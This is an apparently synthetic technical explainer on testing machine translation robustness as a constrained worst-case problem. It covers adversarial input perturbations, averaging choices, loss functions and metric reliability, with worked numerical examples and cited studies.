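# Robustness testing of machine translation as a constrained worst-case problem

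## Machine translation, small input changes and worst-case tests

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Developers usually judge a system by averaging a quality score over its translations of a fixed set of sentences. A robustness test measures how far that quality falls when the input changes slightly, for instance through a typing error or a different choice of word. Below, x is the source sentence that the system has to translate, and y is the reference translation, a human translation of x used as the standard of comparison. A perturbation δ is a change to x, and x' is the resulting sentence.

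A worst-case test searches for the slight input change that most damages the translation. The idea comes from image recognition and needs some adapting for language, mainly because of how translation systems take in text.

### How a translation system produces text

A neural translation system is a network with millions or billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts on example translations. The network works on tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. In early neural systems the tokens were whole words, typically 30,000 to 50,000 of them, and the system had no entry for any other word. This is a serious problem in a language like German, which forms new compounds freely. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed it by adapting a compression algorithm called byte pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single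 characters, counts all adjacent pairs in the training text and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this for as many merges as the developer chooses. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. In the paper's toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges yield the units "low" and a word-final "er", so the unseen word "lower" splits into "low" and "er".

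A typing error that barely changes a word for a reader can give the network quite different input. Under the same four merges, "lwoer" splits into "l", "w", "o" and "er", four tokens instead of two, and the unit "low" disappears. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, measured the effect on real systems. For one English-to-French model, keyboard typos raised the average from 1.25 tokens per word to 2.71. Even deleting letters made the token sequence longer.

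From the source tokens the system builds its translation one token at a time. At step t it computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, given the source sentence and everything produced so far. The notation for this is p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), and the product of these terms is the probability of the whole translation:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

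Suppose that for the German "Guten Morgen" the system gives "Good" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, and "morning" a probability of 0.9 after "Good". The translation "Good morning" then has probability 0.72, ignoring the end-of-sentence token. The formula applies to any candidate, including a reference translation that the system would never have produced. Most systems use beam search, which keeps several of the best partial translations and extends them all, instead of taking only the most likely token at each step. With either method, each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, so one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest of the sentence.

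Two kinds of system work like this. A dedicated translation model has an encoder, which turns the source tokens into vectors, and a decoder, which predicts the output from those vectors. It is trained on sentences paired with their translations. Those that Peters and Martins tested range from OPUS models with 74 million parameters, each for a single language pair, to a version of NLLB with 3.3 billion parameters that covers 202 languages. A large language model (LLM) is first trained to continue all kinds of text and usually then to follow instructions. To translate with GPT-3.5, Peters and Martins wrote an instruction naming the two languages, followed by the source sentence and the label "Target:", and the model continued from there. The wording of the instruction is therefore part of the input, and a tester must hold it fixed to attribute a change in the output to δ.

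LLMs now dominate machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 entries to that year's main translation competition used them, usually after further training on translation, and that Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The programme for the 2026 conference, on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, lists several entries built from LLM agents and a test set for refusals to translate, a fault that older systems did not have.

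### Scores for a translation

BLEU is one of three automatic scores that recur in the experiments. It counts how many of the words and short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference translation, and penalises output that is too short. Only exact matches count, so "physician" gets no credit where the reference has "doctor".

The second score, chrF, compares short sequences of characters, so "appointment" gets partial credit against "appointments". It combines how much of the output matches the reference with how much of the reference the output covers. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements of similarity in meaning and found that chrF agreed with those judgements significantly better than BLEU did.

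COMET is itself a neural model that computes a single score from the source sentence, the system's translation and the reference. When Peters and Martins scored translations of misspelled text, they gave COMET the clean source sentence, which keeps the typos out of the scoring.

### From images to sentences

An image classifier is a network that assigns a label to a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried. People could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals, yet one network labelled a series of them "ostrich". The paper introduced the name "adversarial examples" for such inputs.

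On images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, optimised changes averaging about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced it only to 51%, even though the noise made the digits hardly readable to a person.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples with a short calculation. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size m. If every pixel shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the shifts push the sum the same way, and it moves by εmn. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 0.007, the sum moves by 7. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical movement is only εm√n, or 0.07. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a well-known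 classifier's answer with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

None of this transfers directly to text. A pixel's value can change by 0.007, but the smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character, and the reader will generally notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) can describe adversarial images as those for which ‖x − x'‖ is very small, because subtracting one picture from another makes sense. Michel and colleagues point out that there is no agreed equivalent for sentences. The number of edited letters, an obvious candidate, is a poor guide to meaning. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) gives the example of German "Nacht" (night), which is one letter away from "nackt" (naked), so a system that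 translates the altered word as "nude" is correct. Conversely, a text with dozens of misplaced letters can remain perfectly intelligible.

So researchers allow changes that the reader can see, as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, started from a widely circulated online text that shows people can read words whose inner letters are out of order. They gave a scrambled German version to a native speaker who had not seen the text before, and the speaker translated it without trouble. Nematus, a toolkit behind several top competition entries of the period, copied most of the scrambled words into its English output. A second system, which worked on characters, kept repeating a phrase about the "most important features" of Cambridge.

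They then ran German, French and Czech transcripts of TED talks through several systems. Nematus scored 34.22 BLEU on clean German input, but 3.39 when they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more. It scored 10.68 when they inserted real mistakes, taken from Wikipedia revisions and the writing of language learners, which they could do for about 40% of the German words. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the same kind of real mistakes, and running a spell checker first raised its score only to 25.0. In Czech the spell checker lowered the score slightly. Peters and Martins found later systems much less sensitive to spelling noise, although Kocmi and colleagues still count non-standard input among the weaknesses of the best systems of 2025.

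Another reason to read the older figures cautiously is that Belinkov and Bisk chose their errors at random and put them into a large share of the words. Their experiment shows the average effect of many random errors, but not how much harm one or two well-chosen edits could do.

How well a tester can choose input changes depends on their access to the model. Belinkov and Bisk took a black-box approach, which doesn't use a system's internals. A black-box tester can submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Ebrahimi and colleagues had white-box access, so they could also use the model's parameters. They used these to compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible letter change would raise the model's error, and picked the changes with the highest estimates. They describe white-box attacks as approximating the worst case for a particular model and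 input, within an allowed set of perturbations, which adapts the image researchers' idea to text.

### Why rare failures matter

Ebrahimi and colleagues motivated their work with an incident from the previous year. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook next to a bulldozer at a building site in a West Bank settlement, with the Arabic caption "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. Police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him after several hours of questioning. Facebook apologised. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and release to Magid (2017), who reported it in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook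 post*. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, but police would neither confirm nor deny its report, according to The Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

The cause of the mistranslation is not certain. The usual explanation, given by Magid and in much the same form by Ebrahimi and colleagues, is that only one letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them". But readers who looked at the Arabic word in the picture could not agree on what had happened when they commented on the linguistics blog post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017). Some suspected a confusion with "slaughter them", which differs by one letter, though that would not account for the milder "hurt". One found an obscure dictionary sense of the word the man had used, "to attack by morning". Facebook's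 statement gave no cause. Nothing in the reports suggests that someone had tampered with the text, which seems to have been an ordinary greeting in dialect.

The incident is therefore strong evidence of the harm one bad translation can do, though only weak evidence about typos. Facebook said it was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day at the time, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”*. If one post in a hundred million went as badly wrong as this one, there would be 45 such errors a day. Errors this rare would barely change an average quality score. If one translation in a test set of 1,000 sentences with a mean quality of 85 out of 100 fell from 85 to 0, the mean would drop by less than a tenth of a point.

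For each source sentence, a worst-case test looks for the small change that leaves the meaning intact but harms the translation most, and measures how bad the translation becomes.

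## Writing the test as a maximisation problem

As a formula, the test looks for

δ* ∈ arg max E[L(f(x'), y)], over all δ in Δ with c(δ) ≤ ε

In this formula, f is the translation system and x' is the source sentence after the change δ, so f(x') is the translation of the changed sentence. The output loss L compares this translation with the reference y and is higher for worse translations. E is an expectation, or average, and testers have to decide what it averages over. The constraint set Δ contains the kinds of change that the test permits. The size of a change is c(δ), for example the number of edited words, and the perturbation budget ε is its upper limit. "arg max" means the set of changes that make the quantity after it as high as possible. The formula uses ∈ instead of an equals sign because several changes can tie.

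Suppose the source sentence is "Take two tablets daily", the test permits spelling mistakes that leave the word recognisable, and losses run from 0 to 1. These losses are invented:

| Change | Edited words | Output loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 |
| "tablets" to "tabelts" | 1 | 0.10 |
| "two" to "tow" | 1 | 0.70 |
| Both of these | 2 | 0.75 |
| "daily" to "weekly" | 1 | 0.90 (outside Δ) |

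With a budget of one word, the arg max is the change from "two" to "tow", and the max is 0.70, the loss caused by that change. With a budget of two words, the arg max is the pair of misspellings, and the max rises to 0.75. A developer repairing the system needs the arg max, which is the input to examine, while someone choosing between two systems needs the max, which is the worst-case loss.

A tester can also reverse the problem by fixing what counts as a failure and looking for the smallest change that causes one. If a loss of 0.5 is a failure, the smallest change here is one edited word. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* for classifiers of loan applications and network traffic, where a failure is a wrong label. Translation quality varies by degree, so a tester using this form must also justify the threshold for failure.

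### From adding noise to editing text

The formula descends from one for image classifiers in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ to make that damage small. A robustness test keeps θ fixed and solves only the inner problem, so it maximises the same quantity that this kind of training minimises. Mądry and colleagues trained a network using the full formula, and it still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under their strongest attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour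 photographs, the figure was 46%.

They also point out that if the inner maximum (the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause) is small, then every allowed perturbation is harmless, including those that nobody has thought of trying.

For images, x + δ means adding δ to the pixel values. Words cannot be added this way, so for text δ is an edit operation, such as "swap the last two letters of the second word", which would turn "two" into "tow". The edited sentence is x'.

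Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, maximise over the changed sentence x' instead of the change δ. Among all x' close enough to x, they look for the one with the highest −log P(y | x'), which is the one for which the system gives the reference translation the lowest probability. They write closeness as R(x', x) ≤ ε, where R takes the place of c(δ), and acknowledge that R is hard to define precisely. In practice, they replace up to a quarter of the words with others that a language model rates as likely in the same place.

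Both versions keep the reference y the same when x changes, which can penalise correct translations. Cheng and colleagues changed "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence, and the translation went from "he is a handicapped person" to "one of her handicapped people". The second translation is wrong, but the correct one, "she is a handicapped person", would also have been penalised if it were compared with the original reference. The formula is therefore fair only if every change in Δ preserves the meaning of x.

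Some recent work gives up the fixed reference. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) tries to produce sentences that are hard to translate and scores the translations with a quality estimator, which needs no reference. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens step by step to make texts harder while keeping them fluent. Average translation quality, measured by the neural metric xCOMET, fell from 0.93 to 0.82, while paraphrasing the same benchmark lowered it only to 0.88. Directed search still finds weaknesses in current systems that undirected rewording misses. However, part of the fall may come from texts becoming harder for any translator, which is different from a system failing on a sentence whose meaning has not changed.

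### Three meanings of the expectation

A real test uses many sentences, and its result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the maximisation. Take two French source sentences and two rules for changing them. Rule 1 removes all accents and rule 2 puts everything in lower case. The losses are again invented:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
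| Sentence B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

One option, E max, is to find the worst change for each sentence separately and then average the losses. This gives 0.55, and the arg max has one entry per sentence, rule 1 for A and rule 2 for B. The other option, max E, is to average the losses for each rule over all the sentences and then take the worst rule. This gives 0.35, and the arg max is rule 1. The plain average of all four losses is 0.325.

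The 0.55 is the right figure for someone worried that each sentence might undergo the change that hurts its translation most, perhaps because a hostile user picks the change after seeing the sentence. The 0.35 is for someone worried about a systematic fault, such as a messaging app that strips the accents from every message. The expected loss is 0.325 if one of the two rules is picked at random for each sentence, with equal chances.

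Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, define both options for image classifiers. They call E max the adversarial risk and max E the universal adversarial risk. Their practical example of the second is a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which puts the same pattern on every picture. They also prove that max E can never be larger than E max. A tester who is free to choose a rule for each sentence could choose the worst overall rule every time, and so can always do at least as much damage as a tester limited to a single rule.

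They then look at the cases in between, where groups of pictures share a perturbation. With one picture per group the result is E max, and each doubling of the group size can only lower it or leave it unchanged. So max E will tend to be too high when it is computed on a small test set. The worst of 50 rules on ten sentences is partly the rule that happens to do the most damage on those ten. It is safer to pick the worst rule on one set of sentences and measure its effect on another.

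Ready-made catalogues of changes suit max E well. *perturber* (2026) is a software service with 68 named text perturbations, each with one fixed definition, so studies that use the same name apply the same change. It cites work by Romanou and colleagues in which a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two language models in 63% of cases. That result is about language models in general, not translation, but it is a reason to compare two systems under identical rules.

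Published robustness scores do not always make clear which of the two operations comes first. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as 1 minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks. For the two French sentences, this gives 0.65 if an attack is a fixed rule and 0.45 if it may choose a different rule for each sentence.

The expectation can also be taken over the system's own randomness. Many LLMs draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can produce different translations on different runs. E[L(f(x'), y)] is then the average loss over those translations. In *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, Weiting Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021) estimate such an average by sampling several translations of a sentence and weighting the loss of each according to its probability.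 If a system gives a translation with loss 0.1 in 80% of runs and one with loss 0.9 in the other 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

A worst-case test can mislead if the tester doesn't average over repeated runs before taking the maximum. Suppose the system behaves this way on the original sentence and none of 20 permitted changes affects that behaviour. A tester who translates each of the 20 changed sentences once has a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of seeing the bad translation at least once. The maximum would then be 0.9, and the tester would wrongly attribute the failure to a harmless edit, even though the same failure happens in a fifth of all runs anyway.

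This third average can be combined with either of the other two. For example, a test of an LLM on many sentences can average over runs, then take the maximum over changes, then average over sentences.

### One procedure for both scores

Samson Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, set out a general test that can return either an average-case or a worst-case score. It works along one "dimension" at a time, which is their word for a way in which real input varies, such as alternative spellings or grammar. In the notation used here, the procedure is:

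1. Take a source sentence x and its reference y, and draw a set of changed versions of x that vary only along the chosen dimension.
2. Run the system on every version and compute the loss of each output.
3. For an average-case test, record the mean of these losses. For a worst-case test, record the highest loss and keep the version that caused it.
4. Repeat for all source sentences and average the recorded numbers.

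The worst-case setting is E max. If the two rules for French made up the whole dimension, the procedure would return 0.325 in the average setting and 0.55 in the worst-case setting, a gap of 0.225. Samson Tan and colleagues recommend setting the pass mark for worst-case performance as a limit on this gap. A system that translates everything poorly could also have a small gap, so the gap is only informative alongside the average.

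An average-case score is realistic only if the tester knows how often each change occurs in practice. If rule 1 accounted for nearly all the changes in real messages, the average would be close to 0.35, and if rule 2 did, it would be close to 0.30. The worst-case score is 0.55 however often each change occurs, because it depends only on which changes are possible.

Samson Tan and colleagues argue that when the changes stay within one dimension, the worst-case result is a valid lower bound on the system's performance along that dimension. If the dimension is spelling, for example, the system should do no worse than this however people's spelling varies. Such a bound would be very useful to a regulator or a buyer, but it holds only if the set of changed versions includes the worst possible one.

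Suppose a sentence has 1,000 permitted changes and exactly one of them is disastrous. A test that draws 50 of them at random will miss it 95% of the time and report a worst-case loss that is far too low. The highest loss found in a sample can't exceed the true maximum, so the system's true worst-case performance may be much worse than the test result but can't be better. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about every search method that doesn't try all the options.

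The shortfall can be very large. Uesato and colleagues re-examined several published defences for image classifiers with a stronger search. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% under the original attacks to below 10%, and another defence's fell from 75% to 0%. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose a defence. They think this is largely because defences are difficult to evaluate properly.

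For text, the argument of Samson Tan and colleagues holds only when the constraint set is small enough to try every permitted change, as with a short list of rules or a single swap of neighbouring letters. The maximum is then exact. Larger sets soon have too many changes to try. With ten possible replacements per word, there are more than 1.5 billion ways to replace five words in a twenty-word sentence.

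Even an exact score is an average over the test sentences. Sentence A loses 0.6, more than the 0.55 the procedure reports, and a sentence outside the test set could lose even more.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

A common objection to worst-case testing is that it can give great weight to events that hardly ever happen. If one permitted change in a million ruins a translation, the worst-case loss is the same as if half of them did. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), accept this criticism, but they also think random testing is too lenient, because it can overlook small groups of harmful changes that are still large enough to matter. They suggest a scale that runs from one extreme to the other:

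(E[L^q])^(1/q), where E averages over random permitted changes

When q is 1, this is the average loss. As q grows, raising the losses to the power q gives the large ones more weight, and in the limit only the largest counts. Suppose a sentence has 100 equally likely changes, of which 99 cause a loss of 0.1 and one causes a loss of 0.9. The measure is 0.108 for q = 1, 0.57 for q = 10 and 0.86 for q = 100, and it approaches 0.9 as q increases further.

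However, a value such as q = 10 has no everyday meaning. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure with a setting that is easier to interpret, ρ, which is the share of changes the tester is willing to ignore. The score is the highest loss left after removing the worst fraction ρ of changes. In the example with 100 changes, it is 0.9 if ρ is zero and 0.1 if ρ is 1%, because the single bad change is then ignored. The paper also uses the average loss over the worst few per cent of changes, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk. For the worst 5% of the 100 changes, it is (0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 5, or 0.26, so the bad change still affects the result.

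The choice of measure can decide which system looks best. Robey and colleagues compared ways of training a classifier on CIFAR-10. Three of them were standard training, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and their own method, which minimises the average loss over the worst share of changes. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the fourth column, which gives the percentage of photographs that the classifier labelled correctly under at least 99% of random changes:

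| Training | Unchanged photographs | Random changes | At least 99% of changes | Worst change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The third classifier scores worst on the worst-case measure, since a search could defeat it on more than 99% of the photographs. Yet for most photographs, no more than 1% of the permitted changes were harmful. This classifier is the best choice for someone who expects only accidental noise, but anyone expecting an attacker would be better off with the second.

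In-between measures still need a good search. Rice and colleagues tested a classifier on rotated, rescaled, cropped and mirrored photographs, which resemble text edits in that the tester cannot simply follow a gradient. The average loss was 0.45 and the highest they found was 5.63, on a scale with no upper limit. At q = 1,000, the estimate of the in-between measure was 3.87 with random sampling and 4.89 with a method that moves step by step towards more harmful changes. The second estimate is closer to the truth because random sampling misses many of the high losses.

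These measures are also difficult to apply to translation. To say that a change is among the rarest 1%, a tester needs to know how likely every change is. Robey and colleagues treat all small pixel changes as equally likely, but some typing errors are more common than others, and their frequency depends on the writer's language, keyboard and schooling. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a cautious estimate for cases where these probabilities are unknown.

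How much rarity should count also depends on how heavily people use the system. A tolerance of 1% may suit a tool that translates a few hundred sentences a week, but it would be far too loose for a service as large as Facebook's.

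## Choosing the loss on the translation

A tester can compute the output loss L from the probability the system assigns to the reference translation, from a score of the finished translation, or from the time the system takes. The choice matters because a search finds inputs that raise L, whether or not the translation gets worse.

### The probability of the reference

The cheapest loss is the negative log-likelihood of the reference:

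L = −log p(y | x') = −Σ log p(y_t | x', y_1, …, y_{t−1}), summed over all tokens t

At each step, the tester gives the system the earlier tokens from the reference translation, instead of its own output, and records the probability of the next reference token. If the two tokens of "Good morning" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33.

Developers train translation systems by minimising this quantity. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no beam search. It also changes smoothly with the vectors that represent the input words, so a white-box tester can follow its gradient. Cheng and colleagues maximise it. So do Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021) in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, where they train a language model to make plausible but harmful word replacements.

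This loss doesn't measure the translation a user would read. If the system writes "doctor" where the reference has "physician", the loss is high although nothing is wrong. And because the tester gives the system the preceding reference tokens at each step, instead of the system's own output, the loss misses errors that grow out of earlier errors, such as a phrase repeated over and over. It also requires token probabilities, which many online services don't return.

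Michel and colleagues supply the correct earlier tokens too, but maximise a different sum:

L = Σ log(1 − p(y_t | x', y_1, …, y_{t−1}))

Here 1 − p is the probability that the system gets the next token wrong. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying these probabilities, so the loss is highest when an error is likely at every step. The loss is never above zero.

Suppose the reference is "The physician left" and the system, which prefers "doctor", gives "physician" a probability of only 0.01. Change A lowers that probability to 0.0001. Change B lowers the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 0.3. All the figures are invented:

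| | "The" | "physician" | "left" | Negative log-likelihood | Σ log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.82 | −4.62 |
| Change A | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 9.42 | −4.61 |
| Change B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 5.91 | −2.67 |

Change A adds 4.6 to the negative log-likelihood but only 0.01 to Σ log(1 − p), the loss of Michel and colleagues. It is probably harmless, because the system was going to write "doctor" anyway. Change B adds 1.1 to the negative log-likelihood and 1.9 to Σ log(1 − p), and it may well put a different verb in the translation. A search on the negative log-likelihood would therefore choose A, while a search on Σ log(1 − p) would choose B, because that loss rewards lowering the probability of tokens the system was confident about.

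The loss Σ log(1 − p) has the opposite problem. If a token's probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the loss rises by 4.6, although the system will almost certainly still produce that token. Either loss can rise a lot while the translation stays the same, so a tester who searches with one of them still has to translate the resulting sentences and check the output.

### Scores of the finished translation

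The more direct approach is to let the system translate x' and measure how far a score such as BLEU, chrF or COMET falls. This captures the whole translation process, including compounding errors, and requires only black-box access. For single sentences, chrF is safer than BLEU because a translation that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero on BLEU unless the tester adjusts the counts.

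These scores, however, provide no gradient with respect to the input. A slight shift in the input vectors changes the token probabilities slightly, but the system keeps choosing the same tokens until another becomes more probable, so the score stays constant and then jumps. This holds even for COMET, which is differentiable, because gradients cannot pass through the system's choice of tokens.

Averaging the loss over sampled translations avoids this problem. Take the system described earlier, which produces a translation with loss 0.1 in 80% of runs and one with loss 0.9 in the other 20%. If a small shift in the input changes these shares to 79% and 21%, the most likely translation still has loss 0.1, but the expected loss rises from 0.26 to 0.268, and a search can follow that increase. The calculation needs gradients only for the probabilities and uses the scores as weights, so Weiting Tan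 and colleagues could apply it to both BLEU and COMET. The method comes from training. *RIVAL* (2025) recounts that researchers wanted to reduce the mismatch between the token probabilities that training optimises and the scores used in evaluation.

Using BLEU or COMET as the loss requires several translations for every input, and the gain can be small. Weiting Tan and colleagues made training sentences by attacking a Chinese-to-English system with each of three losses (negative log-likelihood, BLEU and COMET), then retrained the system on them. When they deleted 30% of the words in the test sentences, BLEU fell by 63% for the original system, 56% for the system retrained on negative log-likelihood attacks, and 58% for those retrained on BLEU and COMET attacks. Negative log-likelihood therefore did as well as the other two for generating training data, with less computation. A tester reporting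 how bad translations become still needs to score the translations themselves.

### Relative quality and consistency

Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that a score on changed input mixes up two things, how good a system is and how sensitive it is. In their example, one system's BLEU score falls from 40 to 38 when the input changes, while another's stays at 37. The system that scores 38 is the better choice for translating noisy text, but it is also the more sensitive of the two. To isolate sensitivity, they divide the quality on changed input by the quality on clean input:

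robustness = quality of f(x') / quality of f(x), both measured against y

This gives 0.95 for the system that fell to 38 and 1 for the system that stayed at 37.

In their experiments, the ratio showed a difference between systems that ordinary scores did not. They compared English-to-German systems that differed only in how they split words into tokens during training. On clean text, standard byte pair encoding scored 39.70 BLEU, and a variant that randomly varies how it splits words scored 39.65. With random misspellings in about a tenth of the words, the ratio was 0.74 for the standard encoding and 0.84 for the variant.

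For a single source sentence, the same δ is the worst case whether a tester uses the fall in score, the ratio or the plain score of f(x'), because the clean score doesn't depend on δ. The three measures give different results when the tester averages over sentences. If chrF falls from 10 to 5 for one sentence and from 80 to 45 for another, the ratios are 0.50 and 0.56. The first sentence is then the worse failure by the ratio, even though its translation was unusable before the perturbation.

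Niu and colleagues also propose a consistency score that needs no reference. It compares the translations f(x) and f(x') using BLEU in both directions. Their paper opens with a Finnish sentence that a system translated as "It certainly seems very likely." After a change of one letter, the output was "It will probably darken quite probably." Even a reader who knows no Finnish can see from the two outputs that something went wrong.

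They describe consistency as sufficient for robustness but not necessary. If the two translations are identical, their quality is identical and the ratio is 1. If the second translation had been "That sounds quite probable", quality would have held up, but consistency would still have been low because the wording is different. Strictly, only perfect consistency is sufficient, since "Take two tablets daily" and "Take ten tablets daily" share most of their words but give different doses. A system that mistranslates both x and x' in the same way gets a perfect score for consistency and for the ratio.

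Averages of the two measures agree closely. When Niu and colleagues varied the amount of noise, the correlation between them was 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant, who report consistency alongside the fall in chrF, found that both usually picked the same system as the most robust, except in a test that added an unknown character at the end of each sentence. All these results come from random or generic changes to the input. A search for the lowest consistency could select a harmless rewording instead of a real error, so agreement on averages is weak support for using consistency as a worst-case loss.

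### Quality estimators and the choice of source

A quality estimator such as CometKiwi predicts quality from the source sentence and the translation alone, while xCOMET can work with or without a reference. Leaving out the reference loses little accuracy. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the largest CometKiwi model has a correlation of 0.987 with human judgements, against 0.967 for COMET with a reference. But correlations this high usually come from ranking whole systems, which is easier than scoring a single sentence. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested whether the original 550-million-parameter CometKiwi could pick the translation in each pair that people had rated higher. It did about as well as two much larger models on German and better than both on Chinese.

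Sentinel also ignores the translation and uses only the source sentence to predict how well systems are likely to translate it. It would give any two systems the same score on the same x', so it can suggest sentences to try but can't show that a particular system failed on them. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* describes a rewriting model that learned to lower Sentinel's score without lowering translation quality as measured by COMET-based metrics.

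For any metric that takes the source as input, the right source to supply is the clean sentence x rather than x', as Peters and Martins did. A permitted change preserves the meaning, so a good translation of x' is also a good translation of x. Suppose a system renders "Take tow tablets daily" with the French word for towing. An estimator given the clean sentence should mark this down, but one given the misspelled sentence may accept the translation as literal or misinterpret the typo as the system did.

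How much this matters depends on the metric. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence:

| Metric | Original | Unrelated source | Unrelated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| xCOMET | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 3.2 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

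If a completely unrelated source lowers the COMET score by only 0.04, a few typos in the source will hardly affect it. xCOMET and MetricX rely much more on the source, and an estimator without a reference has nothing else to compare the translation with.

Gain and colleagues conclude that translations should be judged against the source, with the reference only as supporting evidence. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If the reference reflects only one reading, a metric that relies on it can penalise an equally valid translation. In a worst-case test, an edit that only switches the system from one reading to the other would then count as damage.

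Tests of speech translation often have no clean source text, only an automatic transcript with recognition errors. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) found such a transcript preferable to translating the reference back into the source language, as long as the transcript's word error rate stayed below about 20%. Metrics can evidently tolerate a fair amount of ordinary noise in the source, but these recognition errors were not selected for the harm they do.

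### Errors in the metrics themselves

Learned metrics make mistakes, and taking a maximum magnifies them. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 permitted changes, each giving a translation with a true loss of 0.1, and the metric wrongly assigns a loss of 0.9 to one translation in 500. The average loss rises only from 0.1 to 0.1016. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 1,000 translations gets the false 0.9, which then becomes the measured worst-case loss.

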